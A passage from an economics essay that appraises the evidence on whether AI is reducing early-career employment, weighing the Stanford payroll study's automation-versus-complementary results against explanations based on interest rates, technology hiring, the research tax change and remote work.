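The decline grows unevenly with exposure, with most of it coming between quintiles 3 and 4. In the panel of firms present since 2018, the estimates for young workers are +3.9 points in quintile 2, −1.3 in quintile 3, −14.5 in quintile 4 and −17.9 in quintile 5. The large gap between quintiles 3 and 4 makes it reasonable to combine the top two quintiles, but that is also roughly where the occupations change from nurses, drivers and shop staff to managers, analysts and other office workers. A general decline in office hiring could produce the same pattern.

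The researchers also ran the regression separately for four regions, using firms present since 2021. The gap for quintile 5 was about 25 points in the West and Northeast, 16 in the South and 14 in the Midwest. The gap was statistically significant in all four regions, so a slump confined to West Coast technology firms cannot explain it.

Similar gaps can come from different changes in employment. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 21% in the West and about 13% in the Northeast. The two regions' gaps are nearly equal because employment in the least exposed quintile grew more in the Northeast.

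### Older workers as a placebo group

The estimates for older workers are a placebo test for shocks that hit everyone in exposed occupations. Subtracting the gap for workers aged 35 to 40 from the gap for young workers removes any shock that changes employment by the same percentage at both ages. In the panel of firms present since 2018, the gap is −17.9 points for young workers and 0.1 points for workers aged 35 to 40, so the subtraction hardly changes the result, giving −18.0 points.

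But a general cut in hiring reduces employment more among young workers than among older ones. Suppose firms normally replace 40% of their young office staff and 15% of their older staff each year. If demand for office work weakens and firms cut hiring by a quarter at every age, employment falls in a year by 10% among young workers and by just under 4% among older ones. At that ratio, a shock large enough to cause the 18-point gap among young workers would cause a gap of about 7 points among older ones.

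A gap of that size lies just outside the plausible ranges for all three groups over 35 in the panel of firms present since 2018, but inside the range for workers aged 35 to 40 in the larger panel, where the estimate is −3.2. The test therefore counts against such a shock but does not firmly exclude it. The test would be even weaker if older workers' jobs turned over more slowly than in this example.

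Workers in their late twenties are a poor placebo group for another reason. A firm that hired fewer 24-year-olds in 2023 will tend to have fewer 27-year-olds in 2026, so some of the decline at ages 26 to 30 may come from earlier cuts in entry-level hiring. The lab also reports "muted evidence" of similar patterns up to age 34. Those earlier cuts cannot explain a decline at ages 31 to 34, because nobody who was 25 when ChatGPT came out had turned 31 by October 2026. If that pattern is real, either AI is starting to affect more experienced workers or something else is reducing demand for office staff.

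The test also assumes that AI has so far had little effect on older workers' employment. Firms may keep experienced employees for a while even if AI has reduced the need for them, and the lack of a gap would then hide an effect. AI could also make experienced developers more productive and lead firms to employ more of them. Subtracting their employment growth, which would then be partly due to AI, would overstate how many jobs young workers had lost.

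## Whether AI use replaces or assists workers

The exposure score used for the results so far does not distinguish between AI that does a task for the worker and AI that helps the worker do it. The first should reduce demand for beginners, while the second might leave it unchanged or even increase it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate the two using the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks what people do with Claude.

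### From conversations to occupations

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, explain how Anthropic builds the index. Their main sample was a million conversations from one week in December 2024, all from free or individual paid accounts. Claude itself sorted the conversations in three steps:

1. It judged whether a conversation might involve an occupational task. The researchers dropped those that did not.
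2. It matched the conversation to one of nearly 20,000 O*NET tasks. The full list does not fit into one prompt, so Claude first chose among 12 broad groups, then among narrower ones, and finally picked a single task.
3. It chose which of five kinds of use best described the conversation.

Two of the five count as automation use and three as complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation:

| Kind of use | Counts as | Example |
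|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | A user asks Claude to format a technical document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | A user asks Claude to fix a program, runs it, and reports the next error |
| Task iteration | Complementary | A user drafts a marketing strategy with Claude, then asks for concrete metrics |
| Learning | Complementary | A user asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Complementary | A user asks Claude to check a database query she has written |

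Claude could also answer "none", and was instructed to do so "liberally". Excluding those answers, Handa and colleagues classified 43% of use as automation and 57% as complementary.

The next step is to calculate each occupation's automation and complementary shares. Suppose Claude matches 200 conversations to a permit clerk's tasks and labels 90 as automation, 70 as complementary and 40 as none. The occupation's automation share is 45% and its complementary share is 35%. If several occupations include the same task, each gets an equal part of that task's conversations.

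Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by these two shares and by overall use, measured as the number of conversations relative to the number of people in the occupation. Their main results use the index's March 2025 release. In that release, accountants and receptionists had some of the highest automation shares, while registered nurses, chief executives and general repair workers had some of the highest complementary shares. The shares describe only the conversations that took place, so an occupation like general repair can have a high complementary share even if little of the job involves AI. People who ask a chatbot about a repair probably want an explanation, since the chatbot can't do the repair.

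### Occupations with little or no use

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic leaves out tasks with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. If this excludes all of an occupation's tasks, the Stanford researchers put the occupation in a separate group, coded as zero.

More than a fifth of the occupations with enough use had an automation share of exactly zero, so the researchers could not separate the two lowest quintiles and merged them. Some of these zeros may be due to chance. If the true automation share of a task is 10%, a sample of 15 conversations has about a one in five chance of containing no automation.

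The complementary ranking has a similar problem, since a low complementary share often indicates that people hardly use Claude for the occupation's tasks. In the two lowest quintiles, the average occupation accounts for 0.01% and 0.09% of Claude conversations, compared with 0.33% to 0.47% in the other three. Claude labeled many of the conversations in those two quintiles "none". Overall use also rises with the automation share, from 0.05% of conversations for the average occupation in the lowest group to 0.73% in the highest. The researchers got similar results when they dropped occupations with little Claude use.

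### The joint regression

Employment of early-career workers fell in the occupations with the highest automation shares. The researchers found no such pattern for complementary shares, and the quintile of occupations with the highest complementary shares had some of the fastest employment growth.

Because the three measures overlap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues entered them together in another long-difference regression:

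g(o) = a + b₁A(o) + b₂C(o) + b₃U(o) + e(o)

As before, g(o) is the change in employment in occupation o, and e(o) is the unexplained part. A, C and U are the occupation's automation use, complementary use and overall use, each in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between an occupation and the average. The coefficient b₁ is the difference in employment growth associated with one standard deviation more automation use, when complementary use and overall use are the same.

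The estimates are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The later releases pool data that Anthropic published between September 2025 and April 2026.

| Age | Automation, March 2025 release | Automation, later releases | Complementary, March 2025 release | Complementary, later releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | −9.8 (1.8) | −8.4 (1.4) | +1.6 (2.1) | −1.0 (1.9) |
| 26 to 30 | −3.6 (1.3) | −4.1 (1.1) | +1.0 (1.9) | −0.2 (1.5) |
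| 31 to 34 | −1.7 (1.1) | −1.8 (0.9) | +1.4 (1.5) | −0.1 (1.3) |
| 35 to 40 | −1.4 (1.1) | −1.8 (0.8) | +0.4 (1.4) | −1.2 (1.0) |
| 41 to 49 | −0.8 (1.0) | −0.8 (0.8) | +2.4 (1.0) | +2.4 (0.8) |
| 50 and over | −0.6 (0.9) | −0.4 (0.7) | +1.5 (0.8) | +1.4 (0.6) |

Early-career employment growth is 9.8 percentage points lower (plausible range about 6 to 13) for each additional standard deviation of automation use in an occupation. The expected difference between an occupation one standard deviation above the average and another one standard deviation below it is 19.6 points, about as large as the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles. Neither complementary use nor overall use has a statistically significant link with early-career employment.

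The automation and complementary effects for early-career workers seem to differ, although one estimate being significant and the other insignificant does not by itself prove this. The two estimates are 11.4 points apart in the March 2025 release and 7.4 points apart in the later ones. The standard error of a difference can be at most the sum of the two standard errors, which is 3.9 points in the March 2025 release and 3.3 points in the later ones. Both differences are more than twice that sum.

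The link between automating uses of AI and employment growth weakens with age and is close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use is associated with modestly faster growth at ages 41 to 49. The researchers also call the link for workers aged 50 and over significant in both sets of data, but in the March 2025 release it falls just short of the usual 5% significance threshold.

The results for young workers barely change when the researchers use different releases of the Claude data. This is reassuring about the Claude data, but it does not independently confirm the results, because both sets of estimates use the same payroll records.

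### Why the authors see evidence of a mechanism

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the age pattern in this regression their most direct evidence on how AI might be causing the decline. Many rival explanations predict that young office workers will do badly, but not obviously that the damage will depend on whether people hand a task to a chatbot or work through it with one. The researchers say that interest rates, education and remote work would not produce this pattern.

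The regression doesn't test that claim, because it doesn't control for any of the three. Its comparison also resembles the earlier one between office work and other work. Accountants, receptionists and business operations specialists are among the occupations with the highest automation shares, and repair workers and nursing assistants are among those with the lowest. Marketing managers are an exception, because they do office work but have a low automation share.

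The link between automation and employment weakens with age, but a general hiring freeze would also hurt the young most. The contrast between automation and complementary use is stronger evidence, though it is less direct than it looks. An occupation's shares of automation, complementary use and unclassified use ("none") add up to 100%, so if the complementary share stays constant, a higher automation share means a lower unclassified share. The regression therefore compares automation with unclassified use, not with complementary use. However, the estimate for complementary use is also relative to unclassified use, and it is close to zero, so a low unclassified share alone cannot explain the fall in employment.

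### Whether the labels capture replacement

The labels describe how AI relates to the person typing, who may not be the person whose job is at risk. Suppose a senior lawyer spends an hour refining a contract with Claude that she would once have given to a junior colleague. Claude would probably label the conversation as task iteration, which counts as complementary. That is right for the senior lawyer, even though Claude has replaced the junior colleague's work. Conversely, a developer who repeatedly sends error messages to Claude counts as automating her work, although she is still doing the job and may just be getting more done. Handa and colleagues found that nearly all feedback-loop conversations involved coding and debugging, so this second problem affects software occupations most.

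The users may not work in the matched occupation. Someone planning her own meals, for example, counts toward dietitians. Handa and colleagues estimate that 23% of the conversations in their sample had nothing to do with work, and note that directive use included a lot of schoolwork, such as geometry problems. They also cannot see what people do with an answer, so a user who rewrites Claude's draft in another program still counts as having delegated the task.

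Claude's sorting was fairly accurate. In samples of 150 conversations, human reviewers agreed with its label for the kind of use 90.7% of the time and found its choice of O*NET task acceptable 86% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, Claude gets both right in about 78% of conversations. The reviewers could only read conversations on which users had sent feedback, and these may not be typical. Random errors would usually weaken the link between automation and falling entry-level employment rather than create it. Systematic errors, such as labeling most debugging as automation, are a bigger concern.

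Some labels also changed between releases. Office supervisors had some of the highest automation shares in the March 2025 release, but some of the highest complementary shares in the later ones. People may have started to use Claude differently, or the shares may be imprecise.

#### One company's users

Claude's users are not representative of people who use AI at work. Handa and colleagues matched 37.2% of conversations to computer and mathematical occupations, which leaves less data on other occupations. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found just over 3,000 work tasks in its sample of consumer conversations, and the ten most common tasks made up 24% of those conversations.

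The March 2025 release also covers only consumer accounts, but a company that wanted to replace staff would probably build Claude into its own software through Anthropic's programming interface (API). According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Study Tracks AI Adoption Across Countries, Industries* (2025), 77% of API transcripts showed automation, compared with about half of consumer conversations. The later releases include API use, and the estimate of −8.4 points suggests that leaving it out did not create the original result.

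#### Use measured after the decline began

The employment change starts in November 2022, but the March 2025 release covers conversations from after Anthropic launched its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, more than two years later. The last release uses conversations from February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

Cause and effect could therefore run the other way. Suppose an accounting firm loses clients in 2023 and stops hiring graduates. By 2025 its remaining accountants have no junior staff to give routine work to, so they give it to Claude. The automation share of accounting then rises because there are fewer young accountants.

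The way people use AI also changes quickly. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% of the total in eight months. Shares from 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to how people used AI in 2023, when the employment gap was already opening. The Stanford researchers could not have used data from the start of the period, because Anthropic first released Claude to the public in 2023.

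### States that use Claude more

If AI is causing the decline, young workers in exposed occupations should do worse where employers use more AI. The payroll records don't identify which firms adopted AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states. They divided each state's Claude use by its labor force and sorted the states into leading, upper-middle, lower-middle and emerging tiers.

In the leading states, employment of early-career workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19%, compared with 12% in the whole sample. The fall was smallest in the emerging states. (This 19% is an absolute fall in one quintile, and it matches the study's headline figure only by coincidence.)

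An AI effect would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for one. States with many software developers and other office workers will tend to use Claude more, and they are also more vulnerable to any slump in office hiring. The result may largely repeat the regional one, since employment in the same group fell by 21% in the West. The researchers also summarize each tier only by the fall in exposed employment, which depends partly on how strong the tier's job market is for all young people. Their charts show the other quintiles, but the researchers report no estimate of the gap between quintiles in each tier, or of its margin of error. The index measures where people use Claude, not whether their employers have reorganized work around it.

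### Textbook knowledge and know-how

The other supporting exercise tests the authors' hypothesis that beginners would suffer first because AI replaces textbook knowledge ("codified knowledge") more easily than know-how ("tacit knowledge").

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their scores for codified and tacit knowledge differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, they write that they estimated codified knowledge from an occupation's educational requirements and O*NET data, and tacit knowledge from required experience, on-the-job training and O*NET data. In the appendix, they explain that a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, scored 7,514 ADP job titles from their descriptions. It rated each title from 1 to 10 separately for codified and tacit knowledge, guided by O*NET categories that the researchers had already sorted into the two types.

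The researchers averaged the scores for codified and tacit knowledge by occupation and split the occupations into four groups by whether each score was above or below the average across workers, so an occupation can be high on both. Early-career employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

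The scoring method partly determines the result. The researchers' instructions list programming, accounting and processing information as codified, and language models also do these things well. A high codified score is therefore close to another measure of AI exposure, with the same bias toward office work. The researchers do not report checking the scores against human ratings.

The codified result also loses its statistical significance when the researchers control for the share of college graduates in an occupation. The tacit result for experienced workers remains significant with that control, but it has other possible explanations. Leadership, negotiation and coaching count as tacit under the instructions, so the high-tacit group includes many managers. If firms kept their managers but cut hiring, employment of experienced workers in that group would hold up whether or not AI had made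 their know-how more valuable.

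## Tests of technology hiring, interest rates and remote work

Several changes besides AI could each have reduced the hiring of young office workers in the early 2020s, whose jobs also rank high for AI exposure. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, a tax change made software research more expensive, interest rates rose steeply, and much office work became remote.

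Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations with the long-difference regression, which uses each occupation's employment change from November 2022 to June 2026. For technology hiring, they drop the workers or firms in question. For interest rates and remote work, they add a control. The interest-rate control, for example, sorts occupations into fifths by how sensitive they are to rates:

g(o) = a + b₂Q₂(o) + … + b₅Q₅(o) + c₂R₂(o) + … + c₅R₅(o) + e(o)

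The Q terms still mark the exposure quintiles, and the R terms mark the quintiles of rate sensitivity. The coefficient b₅ now compares the most and least exposed occupations at similar levels of rate sensitivity. If interest rates had caused the gap, and the sensitivity measure were accurate, b₅ would shrink toward zero.

These are the estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 in quintile 5 relative to quintile 1, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

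| | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Without computer occupations | not reported | −19.0 (3.4) |
| Without technology firms | not reported | −16.6 (3.3) |
| Control for interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Control for remote work offered in job postings | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Control for whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |

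None of these adjustments removes the gap, and even the smallest estimate is more than three times its standard error. But adding a control can leave an estimate unchanged either because the rival explanation is wrong or because the control measures it badly.

### Technology hiring and the tax on software research

A technology company that recruited two years' worth of graduates in 2021 could stop recruiting in 2022 without dismissing anyone. The number of its workers aged 22 to 25 would then fall as they turned 26. Because software developers are in the quintile of occupations most exposed to AI, this fall would look like an effect of AI.

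The tax change came at the same time. Until 2022, American firms could deduct the full cost of research and development, including developers' salaries, in the year they paid it. From 2022, they had to spread the deduction for domestic work over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new rule, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, which counts as half a year, so it would owe $189,000 in tax on the remaining $900,000, at the corporate rate of 21%.

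If either explanation accounted for the gap, most of it should disappear when computer workers or technology firms are excluded. Dropping the computer occupations changes the estimate only from 19.3 to 19.0 points. The estimates for quintiles 2 to 4 don't change, which implies that all the computer occupations were in quintile 5. The accountants, receptionists, customer service agents and others left in that quintile still show nearly the whole gap.

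Dropping technology firms reduces the gap to 16.6 points, so these firms account for about a seventh of it. They could hardly account for much more, because the information sector supplies only 3.4% of the sample's records. (Computer systems design, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues also drop, belongs to professional services.)

The researchers report the two exclusions separately, but each changes the result so little that combining them would probably leave most of the gap. A bigger limitation is that they identify technology firms by industry code, so an online retailer or a payments company may employ thousands of developers and still count as retail or finance. Banks, insurers and consultancies may also have hired too many office workers in 2021. If they did and later cut back, the gap would remain after both exclusions.

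Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not test the tax change separately, but treat the same two exclusions as evidence against it as an explanation. That is reasonable for most of quintile 5, since few firms can claim a receptionist or a bank teller as a research cost. But manufacturers that develop products remain in the sample, and they lost the immediate deduction too. Congress restored the deduction for domestic research in July 2025. If the tax rule had been the main cause, hiring should have started to recover over the following year, but the gap grew.

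### The case for interest rates

Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive and investing in growth less attractive, and a firm that stops growing can easily stop hiring entry-level workers. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that these increases explain the Stanford findings better than AI does. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, published their essay, *Looking for the Ladder*. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI products and has an interest in the answer.

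Iscenko and Curto Millet mainly argue that much of the decline came too early for AI to explain it. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the employment decline in the Stanford data had happened by June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. For AI to have caused this, firms would have had to decide in that time that it could do junior work, connect it to their systems, secure their data and reorganize their teams. But OpenAI didn't let other companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and didn't launch a version for large companies until that August. Iscenko and Curto Millet also cite a Census Bureau survey from late 2023, in which fewer than 10% of businesses with at least 250 employees planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

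They then look at job postings, which should fall before employment does. They use 238 million US postings from the data company Lightcast and the same exposure score as the Stanford study. They find that postings for the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Employment would have fallen later, as people left and firms did not replace them.

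Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the concentration of the decline among young workers to ageing, as in the example of the office and the warehouse. In their version, a year without hiring shrinks the 22-to-25 group by 25% and leaves the other age groups the same size. They also report that, in the most exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior roles fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that junior postings stabilized sooner. If AI were replacing beginners in particular, junior postings should have fallen further than senior postings.

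They point to differences in industry mix to explain why exposed occupations suffered most. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. They describe these sectors as the most sensitive to the cost of capital.

The postings are good evidence that something other than ChatGPT started the slowdown, but weaker evidence that interest rates did, because the technology pullback and the tax change happened in the same year. Iscenko and Curto Millet do not measure how strongly the three sectors respond to rates. They note that postings for exposed occupations also fell more in early 2020, which would suggest that these jobs are generally vulnerable to economic shocks. In the ADP data, though, hiring fell less in exposed occupations than in others that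 year.

The survey of large businesses may also understate how far AI had spread by then. It measured use in producing goods or services, and a manager who drafts reports with a chatbot might not count that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to half of American workers use AI. Workers can use AI without their employer changing its hiring, but firms may also hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve.

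### The Stanford reply

In their February 2026 reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the occupations most exposed to AI are also the most sensitive to interest rates. They used estimates from *The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market* (2020), in which Zens, Böck and Zörner examined how unemployment in 32 groups of occupations responds to changes in interest rates.

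Their method is a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each economic series depends on its own past values and those of the others. Central banks raise rates partly because of how the economy is doing, so a simple comparison of rates and unemployment would mix up cause and effect. The model isolates rate changes that the other series do not predict and tracks how unemployment in each group of occupations changes afterwards. The Stanford researchers use the total response over two years as their measure of sensitivity to interest rates.

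By this measure, occupations with more AI exposure tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, with a moderate correlation of about −0.33. Construction jobs, for example, are very sensitive to rates but have little AI exposure. When the researchers split occupations at the median of rate sensitivity, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse than average in both halves.

In the August 2026 revision, controlling for sensitivity to interest rates lowers the estimate from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Among firms present since 2021, the same control lowers it from 19.3 to 17.4 points.

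Both sides cite Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite them for the finding that rate increases hit workers hardest when their tasks are easy to automate, which seems to contradict the negative correlation. This is probably because economists writing before 2020 usually used "easy to automate" to mean routine work in factories and offices. A language model cannot do many of those tasks, such as operating a machine.

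#### Weaknesses of the rate measure

The small change in the estimate does not rule out interest rates as a cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure uses interest-rate changes from before 2020 and mainly reflects effects on goods industries. When rates rise, people buy fewer houses and cars, so builders and factories cut jobs. In 2022, higher rates may also have hurt software start-ups that relied on investors' money, or banks that arranged mergers, and the measure would not adjust for those losses.

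In the reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also concede that the rate measure is less detailed than the exposure scores and does not distinguish workers by age. Young workers may be more sensitive to interest rates than older workers in the same occupation. Using unemployment adds to this problem because official statistics usually classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job does not count toward any occupation, so the measure probably misses much of the effect of a hiring freeze on beginners.

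*You're (not) Hired* avoids some of these problems by estimating how industries, rather than occupations, respond to unexpected interest rate changes. Tucker finds that industries with high AI exposure are not especially sensitive to these changes on average. But he estimates that unexpected changes through 2023 could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025. He finds no evidence that they explain the rapid fall in hiring.

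Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe Tucker's estimate as showing a limited role for interest rates, but it is still much larger than their own control suggests. If interest rates explained a quarter of their 17.9-point gap, as Tucker's estimate would imply, they would account for 4 or 5 points. That estimate may not carry over to the payroll data, because it covers industries and an earlier period.

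#### What timing can settle

In their reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept part of the timing argument, because the within-firm decline becomes notable only in 2024. They also found it reassuring that the within-firm estimate grew between the two 2025 versions, but it shrank in the August 2026 revision.

Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the later data. Rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell, but the gap kept widening through June 2026. The narrow age band supports the interest-rate explanation in 2022 and 2023 but weakens it in later years, because nearly everyone in the band in June 2026 had been 21 or younger in June 2022. A hiring freeze that ended in 2023 would therefore have affected few of the graduates in the latest data. Rates could explain the gap in 2026 only if they held back hiring long after they peaked.

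### The case for remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that many studies have mistaken the effect of remote work for an effect of AI. Beginners need more supervision than experienced workers and learn partly by being around them, and remote work makes both harder. Lambert and Schindler cite Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, who found that engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they worked near their colleagues, and that younger and newer staff benefited most.

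Lambert and Schindler treat hiring a beginner as an investment. In their model, the value of a junior worker to the firm is:

V(J) = (m + λV(S)) / (r + λ + δ)

Here m is what the junior adds each year, minus her wages and the senior time she uses. Juniors become seniors at a yearly rate λ and leave at a rate δ. V(S) is the value of a senior worker, and r is the interest rate the firm uses to discount future income.

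Suppose a junior adds $10,000 a year, a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, and the rates are 25% for promotion, 5% for discounting and 20% for leaving. The junior is then worth $35,000 ÷ 0.50 = $70,000. If remote work raises the cost of supervision by $5,000 a year and slows promotion to 15%, she is worth $20,000 ÷ 0.40 = $50,000. When juniors and seniors are equally costly to recruit, the model sets the junior share of hires at V(J) ÷ (V(J) + V(S)). That share falls from 41% to 33%, even though AI plays no part. (The example holds the value of a senior constant to keep the arithmetic simple.)

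#### Separating remote work from AI

Jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same jobs that language models can help with. Lambert and Schindler measure remote work by the share of an occupation's job postings in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one remote day a week or some other remote or hybrid arrangement. Across 683 occupations, this measure has a rank correlation of 0.77 with AI exposure.

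They analyze 243 million new hires from Revelio Labs' résumé data and 407 million Lightcast job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The main outcome is the junior share of new hires, with "junior" meaning the lowest two of Revelio's seven seniority levels. They compare 2023 to 2025 with 2017 to 2019:

y(i, t) = β(A) × A(i) × Post(t) + β(W) × W(i) × Post(t) + α(i) + δ(t) + e(i, t)

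In this equation, y is the junior share in group i at time t, such as accountants in Ohio in one month. A and W are the group's AI and remote-work exposure in standard deviations, and Post equals 1 from 2023 on. The terms α and δ are fixed effects for groups and for periods (separately for each state, in the version by state). The estimates below are in percentage points of the junior share for each standard deviation of exposure:

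| | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI | AI alone | AI, with remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Occupation groups within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |

Adding AI exposure reduces the remote-work estimate by about a sixth, while adding remote work reduces the AI estimate by about 70%. This is how omitted-variable bias works. An estimate for AI alone also includes part of the effect of anything that tends to accompany AI exposure:

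AI alone = AI with remote work + r × remote work with AI

where r is the correlation between the two exposures. The estimates within states imply that r is about 0.66, because −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42) gives −1.35, almost exactly the estimate for AI alone.

The result holds when Lambert and Schindler drop any one of the major occupation groups, and the remote-work estimate is negative with every combination of exposure measures they tried. They also compared firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with others that had similar exposure to both remote work and AI. The junior share of hires and the share of postings open to people with up to three years of experience fell 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had advertised remote jobs.

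Lambert and Schindler measured remote work by what employers actually offered, but they had no equivalent data on which firms adopted AI, so they relied on GPT-4's judgment of what might be possible. When two variables are correlated, some of the effect of the poorly measured one is usually attributed to the better measured one. They simulated this by adding random error to the AI score and found that the error rarely made remote work appear responsible for a true AI effect. The simulation does not cover systematic errors, such as scores that are too high for a whole type of work. Lambert and Schindler say their results do not rule out strong effects of AI on employment.

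Lambert and Schindler's findings on job postings conflict with part of the interest-rate argument. Iscenko and Curto Millet, the Google economists, found that junior and senior postings fell together. Lambert and Schindler also used Lightcast data, but they found that the share of postings for less experienced people fell more in occupations with high exposure to AI or remote work. The difference may be partly because Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's seniority labels, while Lambert and Schindler used the years of experience that employers asked for.

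### Remote work in the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether remote work explains the gap by controlling for it in two ways. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's job-posting measure, with data they shared, reduces the gap from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Controlling instead for Dingel and Neiman's older classification of which occupations can be done from home reduces it to 17.3 points.

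The Stanford researchers also looked separately at jobs that people can do from home and jobs that they cannot. In both groups, employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, for example, rank high for AI exposure but are classified as having to work on site. Remote supervision is unlikely to explain a decline in those jobs, and the researchers say the same of outsourcing. Few highly exposed occupations require on-site work, so the researchers had to merge the two most exposed quintiles for this comparison.

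These tests measure changes in employment, while Lambert and Schindler studied the mix of new hires. The Stanford researchers therefore repeated the analysis by occupation and state on the ADP data, estimating each year separately relative to 2019. The table gives the results in percentage points of the junior share for each standard deviation of exposure, with standard errors in brackets for the ADP estimates:

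| | Lambert and Schindler, 2023 to 2025 | ADP, 2023 | ADP, 2024 | ADP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | −1.34 | −0.76 (0.26) | −0.81 (0.29) | −1.06 (0.30) |
| Remote work alone | −1.69 | −0.31 (0.25) | −0.46 (0.24) | −0.32 (0.31) |
| AI, with remote work | −0.41 | −0.98 (0.30) | −0.85 (0.31) | −1.52 (0.38) |
| Remote work, with AI | −1.42 | +0.28 (0.27) | +0.05 (0.21) | +0.59 (0.30) |

In the ADP data, the AI estimate persists and even grows when remote work is added to the regression, while the remote-work estimate turns positive. This is the reverse of the original result. At least by this method, remote work does not account for the AI pattern among ADP's clients.

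The replication also has a weakness. With both exposures included, the AI estimate for 2018 is −0.59 (0.21), although it should be close to zero if exposed and less exposed occupations were moving together before the pandemic. The junior share in exposed occupations was thus unusually high in 2019 compared with 2018. If measured from 2018 instead of 2019, the AI estimate for 2025 would be −0.93 rather than −1.52, so the decline would be more than a third smaller.

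#### Why the answers differ

In an appendix, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the opposite results come from differences in the samples, since the specifications are identical. But the outcome measures also differ. As they note elsewhere in the paper, they define junior hires by age instead of by Revelio's seniority codes.

The same hire can count as junior by age but not by Revelio's codes, or the reverse. If a company with remote staff stops advertising for a "junior analyst" and hires a 24-year-old with two internships as an "analyst", the junior share may fall by Revelio's codes but does not fall by age. If another company keeps its junior title but gives the job to a 29-year-old changing careers, the share falls by age but may not fall by Revelio's codes. If remote work mostly leads employers to ask for more experience, while AI mostly reduces the recruitment of new graduates,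 both results could be right.

The samples also differ a lot. Revelio's records come mostly from LinkedIn, where office workers are more likely to have a profile, though the company provides weights to correct for uneven coverage. The ADP sample leans toward large employers and manufacturers. The difference between countries probably matters less, because Lambert and Schindler also find the remote-work effect on new hires when they look only at the United States.

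The overlap between the two exposures makes the results more sensitive to such differences. Occupations where AI and remote-work exposure are both high or both low provide little information about which one matters. The regression has to rely on occupations where the two differ, such as receptionists, who rank high only for AI, and family therapists, who rank high only for remote work. A data source with many receptionists and few therapists could therefore give a different answer from one with the opposite mix.

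There is some sign of this in the original study. When Lambert and Schindler dropped office and administrative support, which includes many clerical jobs of this kind, their remote-work estimate within states went from −1.42 to −1.11. That was a larger change than from dropping any other group, though the estimate remained significant. They also found that the overlap inflates the variance of the estimates by a factor of at most 2.4, which makes standard errors at most about one and a half times as large. This loss of precision does not make the comparison meaningless, but an unusual mix of occupations could still distort it.

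Researchers could narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. They could define "junior" by age in the résumé data, perhaps estimated from graduation dates, to see how much the definition matters. They could also reweight the ADP hires to match Revelio's mix of occupations to see how much the sample matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report neither test.

The remote work and AI explanations may also overlap. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate, machine-readable tasks. An assistant who once picked up work by sitting in meetings might now receive written requests and return files, which is also how people use a chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative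 AI. If remote work made it easier to hand beginners' tasks to AI, controlling for remote work would remove part of AI's effect, and neither regression could cleanly divide the decline between the two.

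## Education and trends that began before ChatGPT

Controlling for interest rates or remote work leaves most of the employment gap in place, but controlling for education cuts it by half or more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues identify education as the only control that weakens their estimates. They also find that employment in the most and least exposed occupations was already diverging before November 2022. These two results weaken the case that AI caused the gap more than any others in the August 2026 revision.

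### The education control

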